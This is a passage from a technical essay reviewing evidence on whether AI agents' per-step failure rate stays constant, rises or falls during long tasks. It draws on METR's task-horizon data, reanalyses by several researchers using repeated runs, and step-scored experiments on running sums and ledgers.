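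Hamilton also compared the Weibull with METR's log-logistic curve, which has the same number of parameters. Each fitted better for seven of the fourteen models, and an analysis of all the models together slightly favoured the log-logistic. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible before seeing the data. But in Hamilton's fits, the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's, and Ord concluded that horizons at 99% reliability are "deeply uncertain".

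### Three curves with the same 50% horizon

Suppose that an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours. Here are the predictions of an exponential, a Weibull curve with κ at 0.6 and a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8:

| | Exponential | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% horizon | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 21 minutes |
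| Success on 30-minute tasks | 84% | 74% | 75% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | one in a million | 1.5% | 8% |

The exponential curve differs from the Weibull and log-logistic curves by about ten percentage points even at 30 minutes and four hours, so a moderately large task suite can provide evidence against it. Between those lengths, the Weibull and log-logistic curves give almost the same success rates. Distinguishing a 74% success rate from 75% using only 30-minute tasks would take around 10,000 independent tasks, and METR has 228 tasks of all lengths. Yet the two curves' 99% horizons differ almost fourfold, and their success rates on a 40-hour task differ more than fivefold.

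Telling the curves apart would take data from very short and very long tasks, which raise other problems. Tasks of a few seconds are single steps, and an agent's rare failures on them may have little to do with task length. Barry tried a version of METR's curve in which half a percent of attempts fail however easy the task, roughly in line with research on human errors in trivial tasks. For the agent in the example, this cuts the log-logistic's 99% horizon from 23 seconds to about 10. If 1% of attempts failed in this way, the agent would have no 99% horizon. For long tasks, a suite would need many that the agent nearly always fails, with accurate measurements of how long they take humans.

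### Predicting tasks that a model's fit has not seen

A more flexible curve can fit old results better but predict new ones worse. Barry therefore compared curves by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. METR groups its tasks into about 80 families of similar tasks. For each model and family, Barry fitted a curve to the model's results on all the other families and used it to predict the results on that family. Leaving out whole families matters because prediction would be too easy if the fit included near-copies of the task being predicted.

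The candidates included METR's usual curve, versions with a ceiling on reliability, a Weibull, a curve with much thicker tails and several methods that assume no particular formula. A log-logistic curve had the lowest error on both measures Barry used. It had one slope shared by all models, so only the 50% horizon varied between them. The Weibull, METR's usual curve and a method of local averaging came next, and did about equally well.

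If a shared slope predicts best, most of the apparent differences between models' slopes, and between their ratios in the earlier table, are noise. Under the shared slope, every model necessarily has the same ratio between its two horizons, 0.19, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.84. This ratio is further from the constant-hazard prediction than Ord's original 0.25, but much closer than the 0.10 that Opus 4.6 gets when its curve is fitted separately. A shared slope also fits with Hamilton's finding that κ did not change as models improved.

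Barry tested neither an exponential nor a Weibull with one κ for all models, so the comparison does not directly rank the constant-hazard model. The evidence against that model is that the shared slope is below 1, the lowest slope an exponential could produce.

The choice of tasks affected the estimates more than the choice of curve. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. Removing the tasks whose statements and solutions are public cut its 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a handful of machine learning research problems. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at that type of optimisation problem, so the results may well be genuine.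 Even so, a few long tasks can evidently shift the upper part of the curve by hours.

### Errors in task length

Task lengths are uncertain, though the argument so far has treated them as known. Barry compared different people's times on the same task and estimated that about 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length. Barry also compared researchers' advance estimates with the times people later took, and 80% of those estimates were within a factor of four. METR reduces the error by averaging several attempts where it has them, but most of its longest tasks have only estimates. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that the dataset listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

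Random errors like these make a success curve look shallower than it is. An agent that can do two-hour tasks will seem to succeed at a six-hour task if METR lists a two-hour task at six hours, and will seem to fail at a task within its reach if METR lists a six-hour task at two. The curve then shows too many successes on long tasks and too many failures on short ones, and a falling hazard rate would produce the same pattern. The longest listed times are especially likely to be too long, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to be listed among the longest.

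To correct for this, Barry used a method called simulation-extrapolation, which adds further random errors to the task lengths, measures how the horizons change as the errors grow, and extends the trend back to zero error. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from 0.10 to 0.17.

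The same correction also changes the shape of the curve. The 50% and 80% horizons from Barry's Weibull fit for Opus 4.6 imply a κ of about 0.5 before the correction and 0.66 after it. On private tasks alone, κ rises from about 0.54 to 0.74. Errors in task length could therefore explain a third or more of this model's departure from a constant hazard rate, though not all of it. These figures are rough. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contain, the 50% horizon rose by between 0% and 150%.

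An error that changes the human times for all tasks by the same proportion does not affect κ. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons would not change. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the same analysis, random uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%.

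METR ignores failed human attempts, which probably biases the shape in the opposite direction from random errors. Someone who gives up after ten hours would have needed more than ten hours to finish, so counting failures raises the estimates of task length. People fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, so the correction should raise the estimates for long tasks most. That would stretch the upper end of the success curve and move κ further below 1. These analyses don't show which of the two corrections is larger, so a precise value of κ deserves little trust.

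### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Both the Weibull and the log-logistic also assume that success declines smoothly across the whole range of task lengths, which conflicts with the flat stretch that Fithian and Drew Nguyen found. The simpler of their two models keeps Barry's shared slope but replaces the logarithm of task length with a spline, a flexible curve that in this case can never go down. All 26 AIs share the same spline. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each AI, which predicted no better than the shared-slope curve, probably because no single AI has enough results to determine so flexible a shape.

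Their second model gives each task its own hidden difficulty, which depends on how long the task takes humans, its task family and a random component. Both models predicted left-out task families better than the shared-slope curve did on all twelve of Fithian's scores. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these AIs, the new 50% horizon lay outside METR's original 95% confidence interval.

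If the success rate barely changes over a range of task lengths, that is hard to reconcile with a hazard rate that is constant or falls steadily. Take an invented agent that succeeds on 55% of 2-minute tasks, 50% of 30-minute tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. If we treat these success rates as points on a survival curve, the average hazard rate is 30% per minute over the first two minutes, 0.3% per minute from then until half an hour, and 0.8% per minute after that. The hazard rate falls sharply and then more than doubles. A Weibull hazard rate can't change direction, so a Weibull fit would average over these changes and give a κ well below 1.

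The bend probably arises because METR's 2-minute and 30-minute tasks come from different sets of problems, and the shorter ones happen to be unusually hard for AI for their length. It would be odd if agents really became less likely to fail after two minutes of human work and more likely again after thirty. The bend would then be a property of the task suite, and it affects the estimated κ of every model whose successes turn into failures between 2 and 30 minutes. These are mainly older models. The newest ones rarely fail tasks of 30 minutes or less, so their values of κ depend more on stray failures on easy tasks and on errors in the lengths of the hard ones.

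Over the full range of METR's suite, human time is still a good guide to difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated each task's difficulty from AI results alone and found that a straight line against the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in difficulty. Because the suite runs from one second to more than a day, a straight line can fit well despite a flat section covering a fifteenfold range in the middle. Fithian likewise found that a straight line was close enough for ranking the AIs. The flat section matters more for the shape of a single model's curve, which may depend largely on the tasks between its 80% and 20% horizons.

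Moss makes a broader version of this point in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Four models of how AI horizons have grown fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts. Moss also let tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, so the success curve for a task of typical difficulty differs from the curve averaged over all tasks. Zhao notes that the choice between these curves changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

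### A test on mathematics problems

The shape of the curve could depend on METR's suite of tasks. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the exponential on a different set. Project Euler is a website that publishes mathematical problems to be solved with a computer program. Each problem has a single number as its answer, and the site records how long after publication each user first submits it. Holmes and Schmitt used 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 recent problems. They took the geometric mean of the five fastest solution times as the human time for each problem, since slower users may have started later.

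Like Ord, they supposed that the chance of a fatal mistake might be roughly constant per unit of work. The logarithm of the success rate should then fall linearly with human time, starting from 100% success when human time is zero. For each AI system, they sorted the problems by human time, divided them into six equal-sized groups and fitted such a line to the groups' average success rates.

The line fit most systems well. Across 22 systems, it explained a median of 92% of the variation between groups. It explained 99.4% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, which had the longest half-life (about four hours). But it explained only 47% for GPT-5.1 and 65% for GPT-5, and Holmes and Schmitt could not explain well why the line fit these two worse than closely related models.

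A line through six points is a weak test, because many gently curving relationships look straight with so few points. The line's starting point is more informative. If κ were 0.6, the logarithm of the success rate would drop steeply at first and then level off. As a result, a straight line with no fixed starting point, fitted to six groups spread from a tenth of the 50% horizon to twice that horizon, would start at around 80%. When Holmes and Schmitt let the starting point vary, the median was 106%, and 18 of the 22 systems were between 85% and 115%. That is much closer to a constant hazard rate than to the Weibull curves Hamilton found. They cautioned that the lines for the strongest models have little room to start elsewhere, because those models solve nearly all the easiest problems.

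Groups in which a system solved nothing also had to be left out, because zero has no logarithm, and this could hide a success rate that falls faster than exponentially. Dividing the problems into eight groups instead of six raised GPT-5.4's estimated half-life to five hours and lowered the fit to below 90%. Only three or four of the 50 problems had human times longer than the 50% horizons of the strongest models, so the data provide little evidence about the long tasks on which the exponential and its alternatives differ most. Holmes and Schmitt also doubted that Project Euler suits the theory, because a typical problem requires one mathematical insight, and a solver who has it has little work left to get wrong.

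Even so, the study allows a comparison of the same model on two sets of tasks. Holmes and Schmitt also fitted METR's log-logistic curve, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 3.4 hours on Project Euler and an 80% horizon of at least an hour. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore about 0.3 or higher, close to the constant-hazard prediction of 0.32, whereas on METR's suite it was 0.10. The 50% horizon is uncertain (the 90% interval runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours), so the true ratio on Project Euler could be much lower. But the large difference suggests that the shape of a success curve depends on the tasks as well as the agent. Project Euler problems share a format and a source, while METR's tasks range from picking out a file to day-long research problems, so METR's tasks probably vary more in difficulty at a given length.

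## Evidence from repeated attempts at the same task

A difficulty mixture can make an agent's hazard rate appear to fall during a task even when it is constant in every one. Suppose that an agent attempts two kinds of task, equally common at every length. It has a half-life of 10 minutes on the hard kind and 1,000 minutes on the easy kind, so its hazard rate is always 6.9% per minute on hard tasks and always 0.07% on easy ones. Someone who sees only the combined success rates, and reads them as a survival curve, gets a very different picture:

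| Task length | Success rate | Hard tasks' share of successes | Average hazard rate per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near zero | 100% | 50% | 3.5% |
| 10 minutes | 75% | 33% | 2.4% |
| 30 minutes | 55% | 11% | 0.85% |
| 1 hour | 49% | 1.6% | 0.18% |
| 2 hours | 46% | 0.03% | 0.07% |

The average hazard rate falls about twentyfold in the first hour. By then the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so almost all its successes are on easy ones, and the average rate approaches the rate for easy tasks.

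Demographers have known this effect since at least 1979, when James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard used it to explain patterns of mortality. Frail people tend to die early, so a population's death rate rises more slowly with age than the risk to each person in it. Ord made the equivalent point about AI agents in his 2025 footnote, but did not return to it when he accepted the declining hazard rates reported in Hamilton (2026).

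### What a success curve can rule out

Zhao worked out in November 2026 how much a success curve leaves open. A log-logistic curve with a slope β of 1 or less can always be a mixture of constant hazard rates. This is easy to check when β is exactly 1. Suppose the hazard rates λ of different tasks follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate on tasks of length t is then

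∫ e^(−λt) · h e^(−hλ) dλ = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where the integral runs over all hazard rates from zero upwards. The first factor is the success rate on tasks with hazard rate λ, and the second is how common such tasks are. The result is METR's curve with a 50% horizon of h.

This does not require extreme variation in difficulty. If h is one hour, the median task has a half-life of one hour, a tenth of tasks have half-lives under 18 minutes, and another tenth over 6.6 hours. Slopes below 1 need a wider spread. No such mixture can produce a slope above 1, because the hazard rate on a log-logistic curve with β above 1 rises before it falls, and the average hazard rate of a mixture of constant hazards never rises.

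Hazard rates that change during a task can also produce the same curve. In Zhao's model, a task with hidden difficulty Z has success rate

p = e^(−Z (t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k is the within-task shape, which works like κ but describes a single task: the hazard rate falls if k is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Zhao proved that variation in Z can turn any k of at least β into a log-logistic curve with slope β, and any k of at least κ into a Weibull curve with shape κ. A fitted κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a k of 0.6, 1 or 2.

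The bound works in only one direction because hard tasks drop out of the successes as length increases. This can only push the average hazard rate down, so the average can fall even when the rate within each task is steady or rising. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard rate, yet the Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, lower than most of Hamilton's estimates for AI models.

More tasks or more accurate success rates would not solve this problem, because the explanations predict exactly the same curve. A κ below 1 therefore does not prove that the hazard rate falls within tasks, though it may still fall. Zhao credits two others with making the point informally in 2026. Pranay Mahendrakar recommended publishing the results of repeated attempts at each task, and Ranadhir Ghosh wrote in a software package's documentation that repeated attempts could settle the matter but a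 better-fitting curve could not.

### What a second attempt adds

An agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks might always solve the same half and never solve the rest, or it might solve each task half the time. The two cases look the same with one attempt per task, but if the agent attempts each task twice, it succeeds both times on 50% of tasks in the first case and 25% in the second.

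If a task has a constant hazard rate λ, one run succeeds with probability e^(−λt), and two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt). That is also the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task twice as long. Since this is true at every level of difficulty, it is true of the average:

chance that both runs succeed at length t = S(2t)

where S is the success curve for single runs. In the example with two kinds of task, the agent succeeds twice on 46% of one-hour tasks, which matches its success rate on two-hour tasks. If all one-hour tasks were equally hard, each with the overall success rate of 49%, it would succeed twice on only 24%.

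If the hazard rate changes during a task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed differs from the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. The two short runs each face the risks of the first hour, while the long run faces those risks once and then the risks of the second hour. The long run is therefore less likely to succeed than the pair if the second hour is riskier than the first, and more likely if it is safer.

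Zhao's general formula for r runs is

chance that all r runs succeed at length t = S(r^(1/k) · t)

These are its predictions for a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8. Every row has the same success rates for single runs.

| Within-task shape k | Hazard rate during a task | Both of two runs succeed, at the 50% horizon | 50% horizon for four successes in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | falls | 33% | 1/5.7 of the usual one |
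| 1 | constant | 36% | 1/4 |
| 2 | rises | 43% | 1/2 |

More agreement between runs of the same task points to a rising hazard rate. If runs mostly agree, then tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, and those differences account for much of the curve's gradual slope. At any one level of difficulty, the success rate must then fall more steeply with length than the curve does, and a steep enough fall means that the hazard rate rises.

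In *The Reliability Gap*, an October 2026 preprint, Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría used METR's data to measure horizons for four successes in a row. Zhao reports that, averaged over models, the 50% horizon for four successes was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on METR's original suite and 2.39 times shorter on the enlarged suite. Constant hazard rates would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's model, the measured ratios correspond to a k of about 1.6. Merlet Echavarría was studying reliability and drew no conclusion about hazard rates.

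These ratios also matter to anyone who needs an agent to succeed every time. A model with a 12-hour horizon and the average ratio would have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row on a randomly chosen five-hour task. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the model would need an 84% success rate on each attempt to have that chance. On a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.84, it would reach that rate only on tasks shorter than two hours, about a seventh of its 12-hour horizon. Failures are more concentrated in particular tasks than this assumes, so an agent that has succeeded once on a task is more likely to succeed on the next attempt than its average success rate suggests.

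### How much tasks of the same length differ

Nguyen and Fithian grouped METR's runs into sets in which one AI repeatedly attempted one task. In 83% of these sets, every run succeeded or every run failed. If the success rate depended only on the AI and the length of the task, this would be expected in about 60% of sets. Even that figure is high, because many tasks are much shorter or much longer than a given AI's horizon.

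Some of this agreement is specific to a particular AI and a particular task. Nguyen and Fithian still had to include a separate correlation between runs of the same AI on the same task in their model with hidden task difficulties, since one AI may happen to have learned a trick that an equally capable one hasn't. The correlation also makes extra runs less informative, because six runs that all fail for the same reason provide little more evidence than one.

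Differences between tasks limit what retries can achieve. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, proved that when attempts share some hidden condition, the chance that all of them succeed is at least as high as for independent attempts with the same average success rate, and the chance that at least one succeeds is no higher. In the example with two kinds of task, when the agent fails its first attempt at a one-hour task, it usually fails the next nine too. Ten attempts therefore produce at least one success 57% of the time, compared with 99.9% if all one-hour tasks were equally hard.

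Tran-Truong and Le suggest using the gap between the observed rate of repeated success and the rate expected if attempts were independent as a warning sign. A large gap shows that something differs between tasks or between groups of runs, but doesn't identify what differs. Runs may have the same outcome because a task is easy, or because they share a prompt or stored results from earlier runs. Their tests used simulated agents, so the results don't show how large the gap usually is in practice.

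In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss tried to measure the variation in difficulty directly, using a model in which a task's difficulty depends partly on the logarithm of its human completion time and partly on a random component. An 80% horizon can then mean two things. The "typical" horizon is the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. The two are equal at 50% success, but at 80% the marginal horizon is much shorter, because very hard tasks lower the average more than very easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 48 seconds, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes.

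Moss argued that the marginal horizon matters more in practice, and that METR's method overstates it about tenfold because it gives roughly the typical horizon. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the method is closer to giving the marginal horizon. METR fits its curve to every run of every task, including the unusually hard ones, and never calculates what an average task of a given length would be. For a model that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss gave a typical 80% horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of 5 minutes, while METR gave 42 minutes. Moss withdrew the claim that METR measures the typical horizon, but still doubted that its method gives the marginal one.

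Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the marginal horizon is the right goal but suspected that Moss had overestimated how much difficulty varies. Moss's model treats the listed human times as exact, so if METR lists a six-hour task at one hour, the task appears extraordinarily hard for its length. Barry's own model separated human-timed tasks from those with estimated times. It gave recent leading models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were several times shorter than METR's. Moss accepted that the handling of human times could explain the difference.

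Barry's objection probably accounts for much of the gap between 42 minutes and 5 minutes, although no one in the exchange calculated how much. It doesn't account for all the variation in difficulty, because errors in a task's listed length only partly explain why runs of that task agree.

### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao used this agreement to estimate k from METR's two public sets of runs. The older set has 41,629 runs on 170 tasks, and the newer one has 24,008 runs on 228 tasks. They share 155 tasks but only 1,707 runs. For each model, Zhao fitted a log-logistic curve to the success rates of single runs. Zhao then calculated how often two runs of the same task both succeeded, and measured how far the single-run curve had to shift towards shorter tasks to match those rates. The shift, measured in doublings of task length, is an estimate of 1/k. It is exactly one doubling if the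 hazard rate is constant, less if the rate rises during the task, and more if it falls.

For Claude Opus 4.6, two runs both succeeded about as often as a single run on tasks 1.45 times as long, a shift of 0.53 doublings (95% interval 0.29 to 0.93). If hazard rates were constant, those tasks would be twice as long. The estimate implies a k of about 1.9. The same model's success curve has a slope of only 0.6, which would suggest a steeply falling hazard rate if there were no repeated runs.

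The main versions of the analysis covered more than 600 combinations of model and method, and none produced an interval that lay entirely in the range indicating a falling hazard rate. Zhao stresses that failing to detect a decline does not prove that there is none. Many of the combinations also reuse the same runs, so they amount to far fewer than 600 independent tests.

The evidence for a rising hazard rate depends much more on the choice of data. This table shows how many of the leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) had an interval for k entirely above 1. The totals differ because some versions left too little data for some models.

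| Data used | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base analysis | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Tasks of at least 8 minutes | 4 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Every task weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from separate batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only human-timed tasks | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | not possible | 0 of 6 |

Zhao compared runs from separate batches because the method assumes that runs of the same task are independent. Runs launched together may share a passing fault, such as a broken server, and fail together for reasons unrelated to the task. This extra agreement makes k look too large. Zhao found no clear sign of it in either suite, but the test was weak. In simulations with an excess correlation of 0.1 between runs in the same batch, the test detected the problem at most 13% of the time.

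A correlation of 0.1, however, would not be enough to overturn the result. To return a leading model's estimate to a constant hazard rate, the correlation would have to be at least 0.26 on the enlarged suite and 0.57 on the original one. The data seem to rule out an excess correlation that large within batches for the enlarged suite, but not for the leading models on the original suite. The comparison across batches is therefore better evidence for the original suite. It gives the same result for all five models, although a fault that persisted from one batch to the next could still distort this comparison.

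The result for human-timed tasks is more damaging. Nguyen and Fithian counted 29% of the enlarged suite's tasks as lacking a valid human time, including most of the longest ones. Excluding tasks with estimated times therefore removes most of those that the best models find hard, so the intervals should be wider. The count of 0 of 10 could be due only to a shortage of data.

Zhao's averages suggest that the mix of human-timed and estimated tasks may also have affected the result. Across all the models that Zhao could analyse on the enlarged suite, the median shift was 0.66 doublings with every task included, 0.78 with only human-timed tasks and 0.98 with only estimated ones. The combined estimate is further from a constant hazard rate than the estimate from either part. The last figure covers 13 models instead of 20, so the comparison is not exact, but we would expect a pattern like this if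 the two kinds of task differed in difficulty and the proportion of each changed with task length. Zhao showed that such a change can push the estimate in either direction, but did not establish whether it had done so here. Until someone does, the count of 9 out of 10 deserves less weight than the results on the original suite.

The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. This is doubtful for the suite as a whole, because Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's 2-minute tasks are about as hard for AI as its 30-minute tasks. Leaving out tasks under 8 minutes made little difference to the results for the leading models. That only partly eases this concern, because the 8-to-30-minute part of that range remains in the data. The estimate could also be wrong if METR reran hard tasks more often when they were long, which Zhao could not check from the results.

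Random errors in task length probably work against the finding. They flatten the success curve. Under the usual assumption that the listed time is the true time plus noise, they also make the measured shift too large, which hides a rising hazard rate. When Zhao corrected for them using the error estimates in Barry's METR note, the median shift for leading models on the enlarged suite fell from 0.52 to 0.43 doublings. This correction is too large if the true times instead scatter around the listed ones, which could happen if METR gave the same round estimate to many different tasks.

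On the original suite, some of the evidence that k is above 1 may not depend on repeated runs. Zhao's fitted slopes for o3 and GPT-5 were 1.07 and 1.11, and a true slope above 1 requires a k above 1. However, Zhao gave no uncertainty intervals for these slopes, and METR's published horizons for the same models imply slopes of 0.91 and 0.81. The disagreement may be partly because Zhao used a different fitting procedure and METR's figures predate its correction of the mistake that made its curves too shallow. On the enlarged suite, only one of the ten leading models had a slope above 1, so almost all the evidence there comes from the agreement between runs.

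*The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous paper under review for the machine learning conference ICLR 2027, separately reached a similar conclusion. According to Zhao, it uses repeated runs to estimate the distribution of task difficulty without assuming a particular form, and finds Weibull shapes above 1 after correcting for that distribution. This makes it less likely that the result comes from Zhao's choice of method, but both analyses use METR's data and share its weaknesses. The anonymous paper's estimator may also be biased upwards. In four trials on artificial data that Zhao ran before an experiment, it tended to overestimate the Weibull shape, k, and its interval missed the true value twice.

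### Whether a long task starts out like a short one

Even a perfect estimate of k would show how the hazard rate changes within a task only if the prefix assumption holds. METR's suite has no task with both a one-hour and a two-hour version, so the comparison between two short runs and one long run uses different tasks. It relies on the first hour of a two-hour task being equivalent to a one-hour task of the same hidden difficulty. But a two-hour task may be harder from the first minute because the agent has longer instructions to follow or more files to keep track of.

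Suppose the hazard rate is constant within each task but grows with the square root of task length, so that it is twice as high in a four-hour task as in a one-hour task. The total hazard over a task is the rate multiplied by the length, so it grows as length to the power 1.5. An analysis of repeated runs would then give a k of 1.5, and the hazard rate would falsely appear to rise within tasks.

The anonymous paper derived the general rule for this case. If the hazard rate changes within a task with shape k, and longer tasks are harder from the start by a factor of length to the power b, fitting the data gives k + b. The 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore come from a constant hazard rate (k = 1) and a b of 0.9. The risk of failure per minute would then be almost eight times as high in a ten-hour task as in a one-hour task. A smaller b with a mildly rising hazard rate would fit equally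 well, as would a larger b with a falling hazard rate.

Zhao proved that, except in special cases, no statistical method can separate these possibilities using only the final outcome of each run. Suppose an agent completes 80% of 24-step tasks and 50% of 48-step tasks. We can always draw a single falling curve through both points and assume that every task follows it, so that the first 24 steps go equally well in 24-step and 48-step tasks. That assumption fits the final outcomes perfectly even if most of the agent's errors on the 48-step tasks actually occur in the first few steps.

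The exceptions are results that no such curve could produce, such as a success rate that rises when tasks are lengthened, which would contradict the prefix assumption. Repeated runs can expose a few more violations. Suppose an agent always solves half of the 24-step tasks and never solves the others, but has a 50% chance of solving each 48-step task. Single runs look the same at both lengths because the average success rate is 50%. But the chance of solving the same task twice in two runs is 50% at the shorter length and 25% at the longer one. Under the prefix assumption, extra steps could only lower a task's success rate, so the average could stay the same only if no task's rate changed. The chance of solving a task twice would then have to be the same at both lengths.

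If long tasks are harder from the start, this lowers their success rates, but the success curve still looks ordinary. To detect the effect, researchers have to give models short and long tasks that begin with the same steps, and check whether each run is still correct at the same fixed point. Zhao ran four such experiments on generated arithmetic tasks, and in each, the models did worse on the shared opening steps when the task was longer.

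## Evidence from experiments that score every step

A program that generates a task can also compute the correct answer to every step. Researchers can then see where each error occurs instead of inferring it from the final outcome, and they can lengthen a task while keeping its steps similar. This lets them measure the hazard rate directly. However, the tasks are much simpler than real work, and their length is measured in steps rather than in the time a human would need.

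### A running sum over many turns

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Akshit Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test only execution, by giving the model the plan and all the knowledge it needs. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running sum and reports the result. They ran the task on seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models had to answer without any written reasoning.

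All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant error rate of 1% per step, that would take 69 turns. Qwen3-32B's hazard rate must have averaged at least 4.5% per turn over those 15 turns, so its first-step accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy on later steps.

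Larger models lasted for more turns, although the task requires no knowledge that a small model lacks. The gains did not seem to shrink with size, but the researchers tested at most four sizes per family, which was too few to fit a scaling law. They also tested the parts of a step separately. The models hardly ever failed at looking up numbers or adding two numbers, even over long runs. Errors appeared when the models had to keep a running sum, and became much more common when they also had to look up each number.

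The researchers also recorded whether each sum followed correctly from the one before, even if that one was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell as the runs went on, whereas a constant step error rate would have kept it the same from turn to turn.

### Planting errors in the history

Accuracy could fall because the model has more text to process, or because that text contains the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha's team replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

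When the artificial history had no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which must be an effect of the longer context. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) stayed almost perfect. When the history did contain errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors grew, including in the largest models. The researchers named this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models learn largely by predicting the most likely continuation of a text, which after a long list of wrong sums may be another wrong sum.

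The hazard rate counts only runs with no error so far, so self-conditioning does not by itself make it rise. If one error is fatal, the run has already failed by the time that error can lead to others. Self-conditioning matters when the agent could still repair its first mistake, because further mistakes make a repair less likely to save the run. The results with an error-free history are more relevant to the hazard rate, and they suggest that it rises over 100 turns in smaller models and stays nearly flat in the three largest.

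Switching on the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode removed self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer to those answers. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get tasks right rather than to continue a text, or because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning, but hiding all but the most recent turns reduced it.

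The team also tested how many steps a model could do in a single turn. They gave it a long list of words and searched for the longest list whose sum it got right at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% success |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, without written reasoning | 6 at most |

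If GPT-5's step error rate was constant, it made about one error in 9,750 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet made about one in 1,940. But this test scores only the final sum, so it can't show whether the rate was constant. Newer models have since superseded all of these models. The self-conditioning result comes from models that answered without reasoning, unlike today's leading agents.

Later evidence on reasoning models is less reassuring. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) examines how accuracy on each item in a long answer varies with the share of earlier items that were correct. Reasoning models made fewer errors overall, but like ordinary models they did worse after a poor start. The pattern was weaker for code and stronger for one kind of matrix product. This does not contradict the planted-error test, because a hard problem causes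 both early and late errors, so the two can occur together even if neither causes the other. Planting errors at random avoids this effect of mixed difficulty.

The evidence from realistic tasks has the same problem. Sinha's team read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. But an agent that keeps repeating a mistake may be reacting to its own history, or it may not know how to do the task.

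### Parts of a step that fail at different rates

One step can involve several operations, which may become unreliable at different times. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time, without written reasoning. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had received, copy a code in capital letters and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in its context, right or wrong. Serval did 20 runs on each of two machines, and the figures below are from one machine.

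The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Its hazard rate for copying and adding was between 0.37% and 0.49% per step in every part of the run. That looks constant, but the data are also consistent with the rate doubling in the second half. For recognising duplicates, the hazard rate rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards.

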